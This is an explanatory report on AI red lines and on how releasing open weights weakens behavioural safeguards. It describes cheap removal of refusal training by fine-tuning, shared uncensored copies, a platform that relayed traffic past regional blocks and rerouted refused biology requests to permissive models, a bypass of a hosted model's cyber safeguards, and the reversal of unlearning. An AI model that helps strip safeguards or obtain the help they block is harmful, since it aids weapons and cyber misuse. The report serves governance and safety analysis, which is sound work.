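# Behavioural red lines on AI and openly released models

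## What are AI red lines, and what does releasing a model's weights mean?

An AI red line is a prohibition on something that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does, or that people do with one. Its proponents intend it to hold whatever the benefit of crossing it. Most rules for technology accept some harm in return for a benefit. A government that licenses cars, for example, accepts some road deaths in return for mobility, and then works to reduce them. Because a red line allows no such trade-off, the best-known proposals concentrate on harms that a society could not absorb or undo, such as help with building weapons of mass destruction, systems that copy themselves without permission, and large cyberattacks. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD),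 defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions". It adds that developers should prove in advance that a system will not cross the line, because a fine comes too late when the harm is irreversible.

Some red lines limit how people use AI, and others limit what an AI system itself does. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, restricts how people may use AI tools for video surveillance, whatever the tools are capable of. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of the Forum's council on the future of AI, gives an example of a limit on behaviour. An AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) with access to webcams must not spy through them, even when spying would help it with a legitimate request. Authorities mostly enforce limits on use by punishing people after a violation, whereas a limit on behaviour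 can work like an aircraft safety requirement, which the manufacturer has to meet before anyone boards.

The same harm can be covered by a red line on use or a red line on behaviour. A state can forbid mass surveillance in public places, and it can also require an AI agent to refuse its owner's request to track the neighbours. The main proposals treat help with weapons as a matter of behaviour because their purpose is to stop AI systems from giving that help. It could also seem a matter of use, since the person who wants the weapon is at fault and the law already forbids him to build it. A behavioural red line is therefore a prohibition on something an AI system does or helps a person do.

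### The Beijing statement

Later proposals keep referring to a statement from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western experts. The statement had 24 signatories, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. The scientists also presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI.

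IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a non-exhaustive list of five red lines. Under the statement, no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying. No system may "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, and none may breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. No system should "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. It also prohibits systems that unduly increase their own power, and systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross any of these lines.

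The wording on self-replication and cyberattacks requires that no system *be able to* do these things, which is stricter than requiring that no system do them. A model that could plan and launch a damaging attack, but declines whenever someone asks, respects a ban on the behaviour. On a literal reading, it still violates the Beijing line because it has the ability. The weapons line omits "able to" and concerns the effect on people, so a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens would comply if it gave a would-be attacker nothing useful. The statement does not discuss this difference, and the signatories may not have meant much by it.

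The statement calls on governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, partly so that governments have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". It also puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines.

### The Global Call and its deadline

On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign. About 200 prominent people had signed at the launch. By July 2026 over 90 organisations and more than 300 people had signed, including 15 recipients of Nobel Prizes or Turing Awards and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories include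 Hinton, Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. Some people in the industry also signed, such as Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of Anthropic. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, signed as an organisation.

The Call is a few paragraphs long. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It contains no fixed list, and the organisers decline to endorse any particular red line, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their examples of red lines on how AI is used include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and undisclosed impersonation of humans.

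The examples on behaviour apply at different stages of a system's life. For cyberattacks, the organisers suggest banning the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents" that could disrupt critical infrastructure. For weapons of mass destruction, they suggest banning the deployment of systems that help develop such weapons. For self-replication, the ban would apply earlier, to developing any system that can replicate or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. Another example would ban developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

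By late November 2026, weeks before the deadline, there was no public sign that governments had reached such an agreement. The organisers' own plan for the year was more modest than the text of the Call. They hoped that by the end of 2026 states would either bring a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or issue a joint ministerial statement launching treaty negotiations. On 24 September 2026, the two managing organisations and a third group recalled the deadline in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) and urged governments to open negotiations on international thresholds "now", which suggests that governments had not yet begun.

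Governments produced looser texts that autumn. In "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, presidents and prime ministers asked for mandatory testing before deployment and suggested exploring a new UN institution. The text is not binding and sets no technical thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported, and neither the United States nor China was among the 22 original endorsers. In November six countries and ten AI companies signed a French initiative, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits them to building a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that it contains no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, which helps run the red lines campaign,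 thought it was too weak. The United States and China did not sign this text either, although Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI guardrails with each other earlier in the year.

Other timelines for AI governance extend past the deadline. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risk "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The next session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the Call's organisers had counted on, is scheduled for May 2027. Talks on autonomous weapons, one of the Call's own examples, will run until 2028 with no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

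### What makes a red line workable

An agreement would need testable red lines. The World Economic Forum paper proposes three properties for them. The first is clarity, meaning the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. The second is obvious unacceptability, meaning a violation does severe harm and is plainly outside what societies tolerate. The third is universality, meaning the line applies in the same way across contexts, places and times. The paper also says that a simple filter on the system's output should not be enough to comply. Compliance should require monitoring of the whole system, rigorous testing and enforceable accountability.

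Few proposed red lines do well on every criterion. Almost everyone agrees that AI should not help build weapons of mass destruction, yet the paper's contributors doubt that anyone can define that line clearly, because whether advice is effective depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking. A page of laboratory technique that a microbiologist would find trivial might be what a beginner lacks. The Beijing line on cyberattacks is also unclear, though less so, because it doesn't specify how large "serious financial losses" must be. Self-replication is easier to define because copying consists of identifiable actions with identifiable results.

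For the harder cases, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes a procedure. Policymakers, regulators and experts first mark out behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not. They then work through specific cases until the grey area is negligible. The developer must then show that the system stays on the acceptable side. The post concludes that developers of today's language models "probably" cannot show this, partly because nobody can trace in enough detail why such a model produces a given output.

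### Weights, training and filters

Developers nevertheless use safeguards to try to keep their models from crossing these lines. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving forbidden help. Some safeguards are part of the model and others are built around it, and the difference depends on what a model consists of.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and most AI agents, is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a fairly short program for calculating with them. The program turns text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights therefore determine what the model does, and anyone who has them, the program and suitable hardware can run it.

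A model's weights start as random values, which training then adjusts. The developer runs huge quantities of text through the model, compares each prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. What the model learns about chemistry or computer networks is spread across billions of these numbers, so an editor can't look up a single entry and delete it.

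A model fresh from this process will continue a request for a nerve agent recipe much as it continues any other text. Refusal training teaches it to decline. The developer shows the model forbidden requests paired with refusals, or lets it respond and rewards refusals, which adjusts the weights until refusal becomes the likely reply. This safeguard is part of the weights, so copying them copies the safeguard too. Refusal training changes what the model tends to say but can leave much of the underlying knowledge in place, so a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, in the sense of the Beijing wording.

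Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of chosen examples, often a few hundred or a few thousand. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write discharge notes in its house style, or a company might do it to improve the model's Swahili. Someone who has the weights can also use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals. A modified copy is a version that someone other than the developer has changed, for any reason. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard from the weights.

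A filter is a program separate from the main model's weights, often a smaller model that classifies text as permitted or forbidden. It can check requests before they reach the main model and answers before they reach the user, and it blocks whatever it classifies as forbidden. Because the filter is separate, its operator can tighten it quickly without retraining the main model, or switch it off.

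### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or another provider, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. If a user asks for help culturing a dangerous pathogen, a filter may block the request before it reaches the model, or the model may refuse. If the model answers, a second filter may block the answer. The provider may also later notice a pattern in the account's requests and close the account. The user sees the model's text but never has its weights. The provider can also fix a safeguard for all users at once or withdraw the model.

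An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. (People often call such models open source, though strictly that term requires more, such as the code used in training.) The same request now goes to a computer that the user owns or rents. The model still has its refusal training at first, because that training is part of the weights. A filter runs only if the user installs one, and the developer sees neither the request nor the answer. The developer can publish a better version but cannot recall copies already downloaded. A licence may forbid certain uses, but like any other rule for people, it works through the threat of a penalty. A provider can also host an open-weight model with filters around it, while other people run the same weights without them.

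The most capable open-weight models have in recent years tended to trail the most capable hosted ones by months rather than years.

A few more terms help in deciding whether to publish a model's weights. An ordinary test examines the model as the developer ships it, with safeguards such as refusals in place. A worst-case evaluation measures what the model can do after testers have removed its safeguards and trained it to be better at dangerous tasks, as a determined user might. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. A model with alarming abilities may add little risk if equally able models are already available. A release limit is a rule that a developer may not publish a model's weights, or may publish them only in stages, if the model fails a stated test.

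## What happens to a red line once the weights are published?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, refusal training is the only safeguard from the hosted version that stays with every copy, and people can remove it in minutes. How much this weakens a red line depends on what the line requires.

### One forbidden request, hosted and downloaded

In May 2026 someone asked Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic, for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on accounts the company had banned, a filter for risky biology blocked the request.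 The company's staff investigated further because the application said that the work would take place at a military research institute.

Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. The platform sent their traffic through the United States to get around the regional block. Anthropic banned every account it could connect with the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told governments and other AI companies what it had found. The operator regained access within days. The operator also changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, which Anthropic does not name.

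The filters worked better in some of the report's five biology cases than in others. In a case on bird flu, they restricted a researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models for several weeks, which the company estimates gave mostly clerical help. In another case, Claude drafted a complete grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour, and no filter blocked the work. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices from obtaining known weapons of catastrophic potential. The company concluded that it cannot separate beneficial from harmful research at this level with a filter alone, and that it needs to know who its users are.

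Anthropic selected these cases itself, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The cases are better evidence of what a provider can see and do than of weapons prevented. They also provide little evidence of how common such work is. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of all kinds.

Suppose the same person had typed the same request into an open-weight model on a computer at the institute, with no filter installed. If the model refused, the user could download a copy that someone else had already modified to remove the refusals, and ask again. The application would still mention the military institute, but nobody at the developer would read it, and there would be no account to ban. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* pointed out that Anthropic could make its disclosure partly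 because its models run on a closed system that the company oversees.

One of Anthropic's other cases involved both kinds of model. A subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Mass surveillance is among the uses that the organisers of the Global Call suggest forbidding. The platform ran on a local model on the service's premises. Anthropic banned the account, which cut the subscriber off from further help with the design, but it acknowledges that the ban had no effect on the platform itself.

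### What becomes of each safeguard

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains which safeguards developers lose when they publish weights. The table lists the main ones. "Graded access" means giving different users different versions of a model, or the same version with different safeguards, depending on who they are. "Correction" means repairing a safeguard after someone finds a weakness in it.

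| Safeguard | Where it runs for a hosted model | Who controls it there | What is left after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | The developer | Every original copy has it, until someone removes it |
| Input and output filters | On the provider's servers, next to the model | The provider | Only what users choose to install, and they can switch it off |
| Account monitoring | In the provider's records of users and requests | The provider | Nothing on private machines; a company that hosts the model can still monitor its own customers |
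| Graded access | At the point where users sign up or log in | The provider | Nothing once anyone can download the weights |
| Correction | On the provider's servers, for all users at once | The provider | The developer can publish a better version, which users are free to ignore |
| Withdrawal | On the provider's servers | The provider, or a government that gives it an order | Websites can stop offering the download, but existing copies still work |

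The last column describes the position of a user who wants to get past the safeguards, which most users don't. The UK government's AI Security Institute considers it worthwhile to publish filters with open weights, even though users can trivially disable them. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that such filters protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that other companies can build them into their products. Taking down a download page also gives partial protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere.

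Red lines on weapons and cyberattacks are mainly meant to stop people who are motivated to cause harm. A filter that prevents careless mistakes is useful, but it doesn't stop a user who has read how to turn it off.

Hosted and openly released models differ most visibly in how they can be corrected. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose published weights people were downloading over three million times a month from one website. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a repaired version and asked people to switch.

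### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government has also forced a company to withdraw a hosted model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

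The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one instance the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, as Axios confirmed in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

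Anthropic carried out the order on the day it arrived but thought it was a mistake. It argued that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that recalling a model over such a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Nobody disputed that the government could withdraw the model.

The same order would have achieved much less against published weights. At the download rate of gpt-oss-120b, people would have downloaded the model around 300,000 times in the three days between release and order. Some of those downloads would have been repeats or automated, but a single surviving copy is enough to make more. The government could have told the developer and the hosting websites to stop offering the file, which the UK AI Security Institute still recommends as a way to slow the spread. But the government could not have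 restored the safeguards on copies that people already had, or returned the model to trusted users first.

In its defence, Anthropic tested whether other models could write the same demonstration code, to show that Fable 5 had revealed nothing special. All of them could, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. If the demonstration had been dangerous, withdrawing Fable 5 would still have left the same help available from a model that no government could recall.

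### How cheaply people remove refusal training

Refusal training is the only safeguard that goes with every copy, so it matters how hard it is to remove. In May 2026, Financial Times journalists used a free tool that anyone can download to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the newspaper's article. The modified copy then answered questions about a poison that the original had declined to discuss. Together with Alice, an AI safety company, they also tested a modified copy of Google's Gemma 3, which answered a question about a chemical attack and produced code for stealing credit card data.

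The demonstration covered only a few models and questions. It showed that the modified copies stopped refusing, but not whether their answers would have helped anyone. A model that gives wrong instructions for a poison has lost its safeguard without crossing a red line on weapons. Still, the test helps show how hard it is to remove safeguards, because journalists are much closer to ordinary users than the researchers who usually do this work.

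Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told the American broadcaster NPR that removing a model's safeguards used to take a senior data scientist, but now a person with internet access and a laptop worth about 400 dollars can do it. His company sells safety testing and has an interest in the problem looking serious. But the person who made the tool, who is on the opposite side of the debate, also describes the process as quick. He says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

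Researchers who have reviewed the technical literature agree about the direction. Bengio and colleagues, whose report more than 100 experts helped to prepare and which makes no policy recommendations, write that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from hosted ones. The UK AI Security Institute says that people can do it quickly and cheaply. It adds that this holds even for the training methods that developers had designed to resist tampering, which someone could undo in minutes with a few dozen examples. Casper and colleagues go further and argue that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model, so that developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. (Whether newer methods can make it burdensome enough is the subject of a separate line of research.)

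Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. Casper and colleagues point to experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless examples had this effect. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for discharge notes could therefore end up, without noticing, with one that refuses less than the original.

When the Financial Times presented its results to Google and Meta, neither company defended refusal training. Google called the removal of refusals a known technical challenge for all open models, and said that its own models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses its models' capabilities first and does not publish a version that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient countermeasures. Both replies focus on what a model can do rather than what it refuses to do, which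 makes sense if refusals are so easy to remove.

Very large models need far more computing hardware than a household owns, which prevents many individuals from modifying them or running them at home. A company or criminal group could still rent the hardware and sell access to a modified copy over the internet, as legitimate providers do with the original.

### One modified copy, many users

Most people who want a model without refusals can look for a modified copy on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, instead of removing the refusals themselves. By the end of May 2026, the site listed over 6,000 copies modified with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a republished NPR report. By about the start of October, CBS News found more than 8,000 using a search phrase for the same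 technique.

A search of this sort relies on labels, so it misses copies whose makers described them differently, and it can count several versions of basically the same copy. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a measurement study of uncensored models and their use in cybercrime, looked for such models regardless of how people had made them. It identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. The number created each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 1,916 of the 11,598, about one in six, as unsuitable for some audiences.

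Downloads give an idea of how far each copy spreads. The maker of the tool that the Financial Times used says that people have created more than 3,500 modified models with it, and that users have downloaded these 13 million times. That comes to

13,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 3,700 downloads per modified model.

The toolmaker, who is proud of his tool, reported these numbers himself. But *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which used the website's statistics, found a higher average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model. Neither average describes a typical copy, because a few popular ones probably account for a large share of the downloads. The models in the study had received only seven "likes" each. One person can also download many models, or the same one repeatedly. Even if nine out of ten downloads were repeats or automated, the toolmaker's numbers would still leave about 370 per copy.

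Sharing a copy of a model with its safeguard removed weakens the safeguard, because the cost of removal is spread over everyone who uses the copy. If removal costs *C* and *n* people use the copy, the cost per user is *C/n*. If removal took 10,000 dollars' worth of skilled work, far more than the ten minutes of the newspaper test, the cost would be 2.70 dollars each for 3,700 users, or about 65 cents each for 15,461. In practice, users usually pay nothing, because the person who did the work gives the copy away.

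So tamper resistance should be judged by whether it stops, or at least discourages, the most skilled person willing to share a modified copy, rather than by whether an average user could overcome it. Once shared, that copy will work just as well years later. Ways of getting around a hosted model's safeguards can also spread among users, but they tend to stop working sooner because the provider can respond, as Anthropic did with its new filter.

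It is much less clear how people use the copies than how many copies exist. Developers cannot see users' requests, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News mentions people who make pornography, a fraudster looking for help with scam calls, and someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model. It also mentions legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The toolmaker regards AI models as tools comparable to search engines and objects to a handful of companies deciding which answers are acceptable.

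The evidence of harm is firmer for models that produce images. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Criminals therefore do adopt modified copies when these give them what they want, but the same may not happen with weapons, where a would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

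### The argument step by step

These findings support an argument that publishing a model's weights can defeat a behavioural red line even if the published model refuses every forbidden request. Take the line on help with weapons of mass destruction:

1. The red line is meant to keep the forbidden help away from everyone, including people who make an effort to get it.
2. After release, refusal training is the only safeguard that goes with every copy of the model.
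3. People can remove refusal training cheaply and keep the model's knowledge and skills.
4. Anyone can use the resulting modified copy, and nobody can recall it.
5. If enough people download the model, at least one of them will make such a copy and share it.
6. Without its refusals, the model is able to give the forbidden help.
7. Therefore, publishing the weights makes the forbidden help available, however reliably the original model refuses.

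Steps 2 and 4 are about as well supported as claims in this field get, since both follow from giving someone a file. Step 5 is a prediction about people, but a safe one for any well-known model. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version without refusals. This is a fair description of popular models, though surely an exaggeration for obscure ones that nobody bothers to modify.

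Step 3 claims that removal takes few resources and that the model stays competent afterwards. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim, but the second is less secure, and testers need to measure how much competence remains for each model and each method. A developer could also try to make step 3 false by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model can't give useful answers once it stops refusing. If that works, step 6 is also false.

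Because red lines on weapons concern harms that have to be prevented in advance, step 1 cannot be answered just by pointing out that laws against burglary are worth having even though burglaries happen. A more serious objection is that hosted models do not fully satisfy step 1 either. Anthropic itself suspects that no provider can currently build safeguards that nobody can get around. The comparison is therefore between hosted models, whose safeguards sometimes fail but which the provider can repair, and models with published weights, whose safeguards anyone interested can remove permanently.

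Step 6 accounts for almost all the differences between one release and another. The argument gives no reason to withhold a small model that summarises letters, because such a model contains no knowledge that would help an attacker. It applies fully only to a model that, once modified, could substantially help someone build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading hosted models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, so a dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted model could soon appear in an open-weight one.

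The conclusion is also limited, because another model may already offer the same help, which would make the marginal risk of a release small. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that a series of releases can add a great deal of risk even if each one adds an acceptable amount.

### Three readings of a red line

"AI must not help anyone build a biological weapon" can mean at least three things: a duty of the developer, a disposition of the model (what it tends to do when someone asks), or a limit on the model's ability. These are easy to confuse on a hosted model, because the developer fulfils its duty largely by giving the model the right disposition and surrounding it with filters. The differences become clearer once the weights are published.

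A red line can be read as a duty of the developer, meaning that a company must do or prevent certain things. The duty still applies after release, but release changes when the company can fulfil it. A company that hosts its model can keep working on its safeguards and has another chance to prevent a violation with every request, whereas for an open-weight model its last effective decision is whether to publish.

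Developers have a weak case for disclaiming responsibility for modified copies of their models when the modification is easy, common and predictable. A developer might argue that it did its duty by publishing a model that refuses, and that whoever modifies a copy is responsible for it. This argument has some merit, since we do not usually blame a manufacturer for everything that customers do to its products, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as unclear who should answer for harm from a modified model. But a company that knows people will remove the refusals within hours can hardly count on those refusals when it decides whether the release is safe. A duty only to ship a refusing model would still be met after release, but it would protect nobody from a determined attacker. A duty to prevent the harm would require the company to take modified copies into account before it publishes anything.

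**A disposition of the model.** On this reading, a red line means that the model declines when asked for forbidden help. Developers can test this, and most safety tests of finished models do. The results apply to the weights tested but aren't reliable for a copy that someone has since changed, so developers can't guarantee a red line in this sense once the weights are released.

Red lines still provide a useful default after the weights are published, because someone who downloads the original model and never modifies it gets one that refuses. This matters particularly for red lines that a system could cross without a malicious user, for instance by copying itself to another computer during an ordinary task. A model with no tendency to do this when released will probably not acquire one while helping someone with spreadsheets. The default does not protect against people who want the forbidden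 behaviour and are prepared to train or instruct a copy to produce it.

Read literally, the Beijing statement's lines on self-replication and cyberattacks limit what a model is able to do, and those limits still apply after release. Publishing a model's weights does not give it the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack on its developer's servers, and a model that already had that ability violated the line before anyone downloaded it.

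Reading a red line as a limit on ability raises two complications. First, people who have the weights can train the model further and connect it to new tools, so it may become more capable after release. A developer who wants to show that a published model respects the line therefore needs a worst-case evaluation. Second, this reading is severe on hosted models. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and the company gives selected partners access to the model so that they can repair their systems first. A strict limit on ability might forbid this model altogether, including its defensive uses, however carefully Anthropic chose the partners.

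The Beijing line on self-replication has another gap after release because it exempts copying that humans approve and assist. For a hosted model, those humans are the people in charge at the developer, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can approve and assist. Unless the rule states whose approval counts, a single reckless user could satisfy the exception.

One of the Global Call's examples of a red line is that people must always be able to shut a system down immediately. Users can switch off their own downloaded copies of a published model, but nobody can switch off all the copies. Whether the model meets this requirement therefore depends on whether "the system" means one running copy or every copy.

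The weapons line in the Beijing statement does not fit neatly under any of the three readings. It concerns the effect on people, which depends on the model's knowledge and on whatever stops them from accessing it. The same weights could therefore comply with the line while they run behind filters and monitoring on the developer's servers, and violate it once the developer publishes them.

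## Can a safeguard be made to survive modification?

No known safeguard holds against everyone who has the weights, but some last far longer than refusal training. The most durable so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that a modified copy can give little dangerous help even if it no longer refuses. This suits the red line on biological weapons better than the one on cyberattacks, and there is little reason to expect it to work for self-replication.

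A developer could respond in two ways to the argument that publishing weights defeats a red line. The developer could try to make safeguards hard to remove, or try to leave nothing dangerous in the weights.

### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards hard to remove. Typically, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of its model on dangerous material, measures how much the copy improves, and adjusts the original so that the same attack will achieve less. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai describe the aim in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) as making removal take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

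The results fall far short of that aim. Researchers who propose a method often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other people attack such methods, the best withstand around several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. A step is one adjustment of the weights, which usually uses several examples. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

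One likely reason for the gap is that each developer trains against only a narrow class of attacks, and an attacker can use a different one. Casper and colleagues think training against a wider range might help. They also consider it possible that some kinds of knowledge will remain recoverable whatever method is applied after the main training.

### Unlearning

Unlearning also starts from a finished model, but it targets the dangerous knowledge itself. The developer trains the model to do badly on a set of dangerous text and as well as before on a set of harmless text. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, pushes the numbers that dangerous text produces inside the model away from their original pattern, so that later layers can no longer use them.

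A little fine-tuning brings back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, put the amount at fewer than 100 examples. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite 2024 research that broke leading methods with as few as ten examples, none related to the removed subject. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model a subject such as virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had only made it harder to reach.

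In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The protection soon stopped working, so people can undo unlearning by accident, as they can refusal training.

The same researchers tried replacing the knowledge with falsehoods. They had another model rewrite thousands of biology documents to make their content wrong, then mixed the false versions into the last stage of training. This was not convincingly better than leaving the real documents out, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores on questions about biological threats. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the multiple-choice test.

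### Why the reported figures differ

Measurements of how much training it takes to remove a safeguard are not directly comparable, because they come from different safeguards and different attacks. The best tamper-resistant methods have lasted roughly several hundred steps when outsiders attacked them. In a number of studies, fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning, and as few as ten unrelated examples were enough against particular unlearning methods.

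The units also differ. Each step in the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used 16 passages of text. At that rate, 100 examples would fill about six steps, and 300 steps would use 4,800 passages. This conversion is not fixed, because an attacker can use a different number of passages per step or go through the same ten examples many times.

A figure for how long a safeguard lasted is also less informative than one for how little effort it took to break it. The first holds only until somebody tries a better attack, but a low-effort attack that has worked once will keep working on every copy with that safeguard. For a developer deciding whether to publish a model, the figure that matters is the effort required by the easiest known attack on its chosen method.

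The differences in cost are small. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That is unlikely to deter a group trying to build a weapon, though it might put off a curious teenager.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In training-data filtering, the developer removes text about a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject rather than recover knowledge the model already has. O'Brien and colleagues at the research organisation EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this by training several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

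The training data was too large for people to read, so the filter had to be automated and use little computing power. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A simple program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. About 92% of the documents had fewer than two and needed no further check. A small classifier, trained on documents labelled by experts and another model, could review the rest and keep the harmless ones. The whole procedure used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

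The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the search had caught, about 8.4% of the main training data. Much of this was harmless, but the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. They expect that better classifiers would remove fewer harmless documents.

The team measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test on subjects close to biological weapons, such as how viruses become transmissible through the air. The questions are deliberately harmless and serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately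 and cannot compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general knowledge showed no decline.

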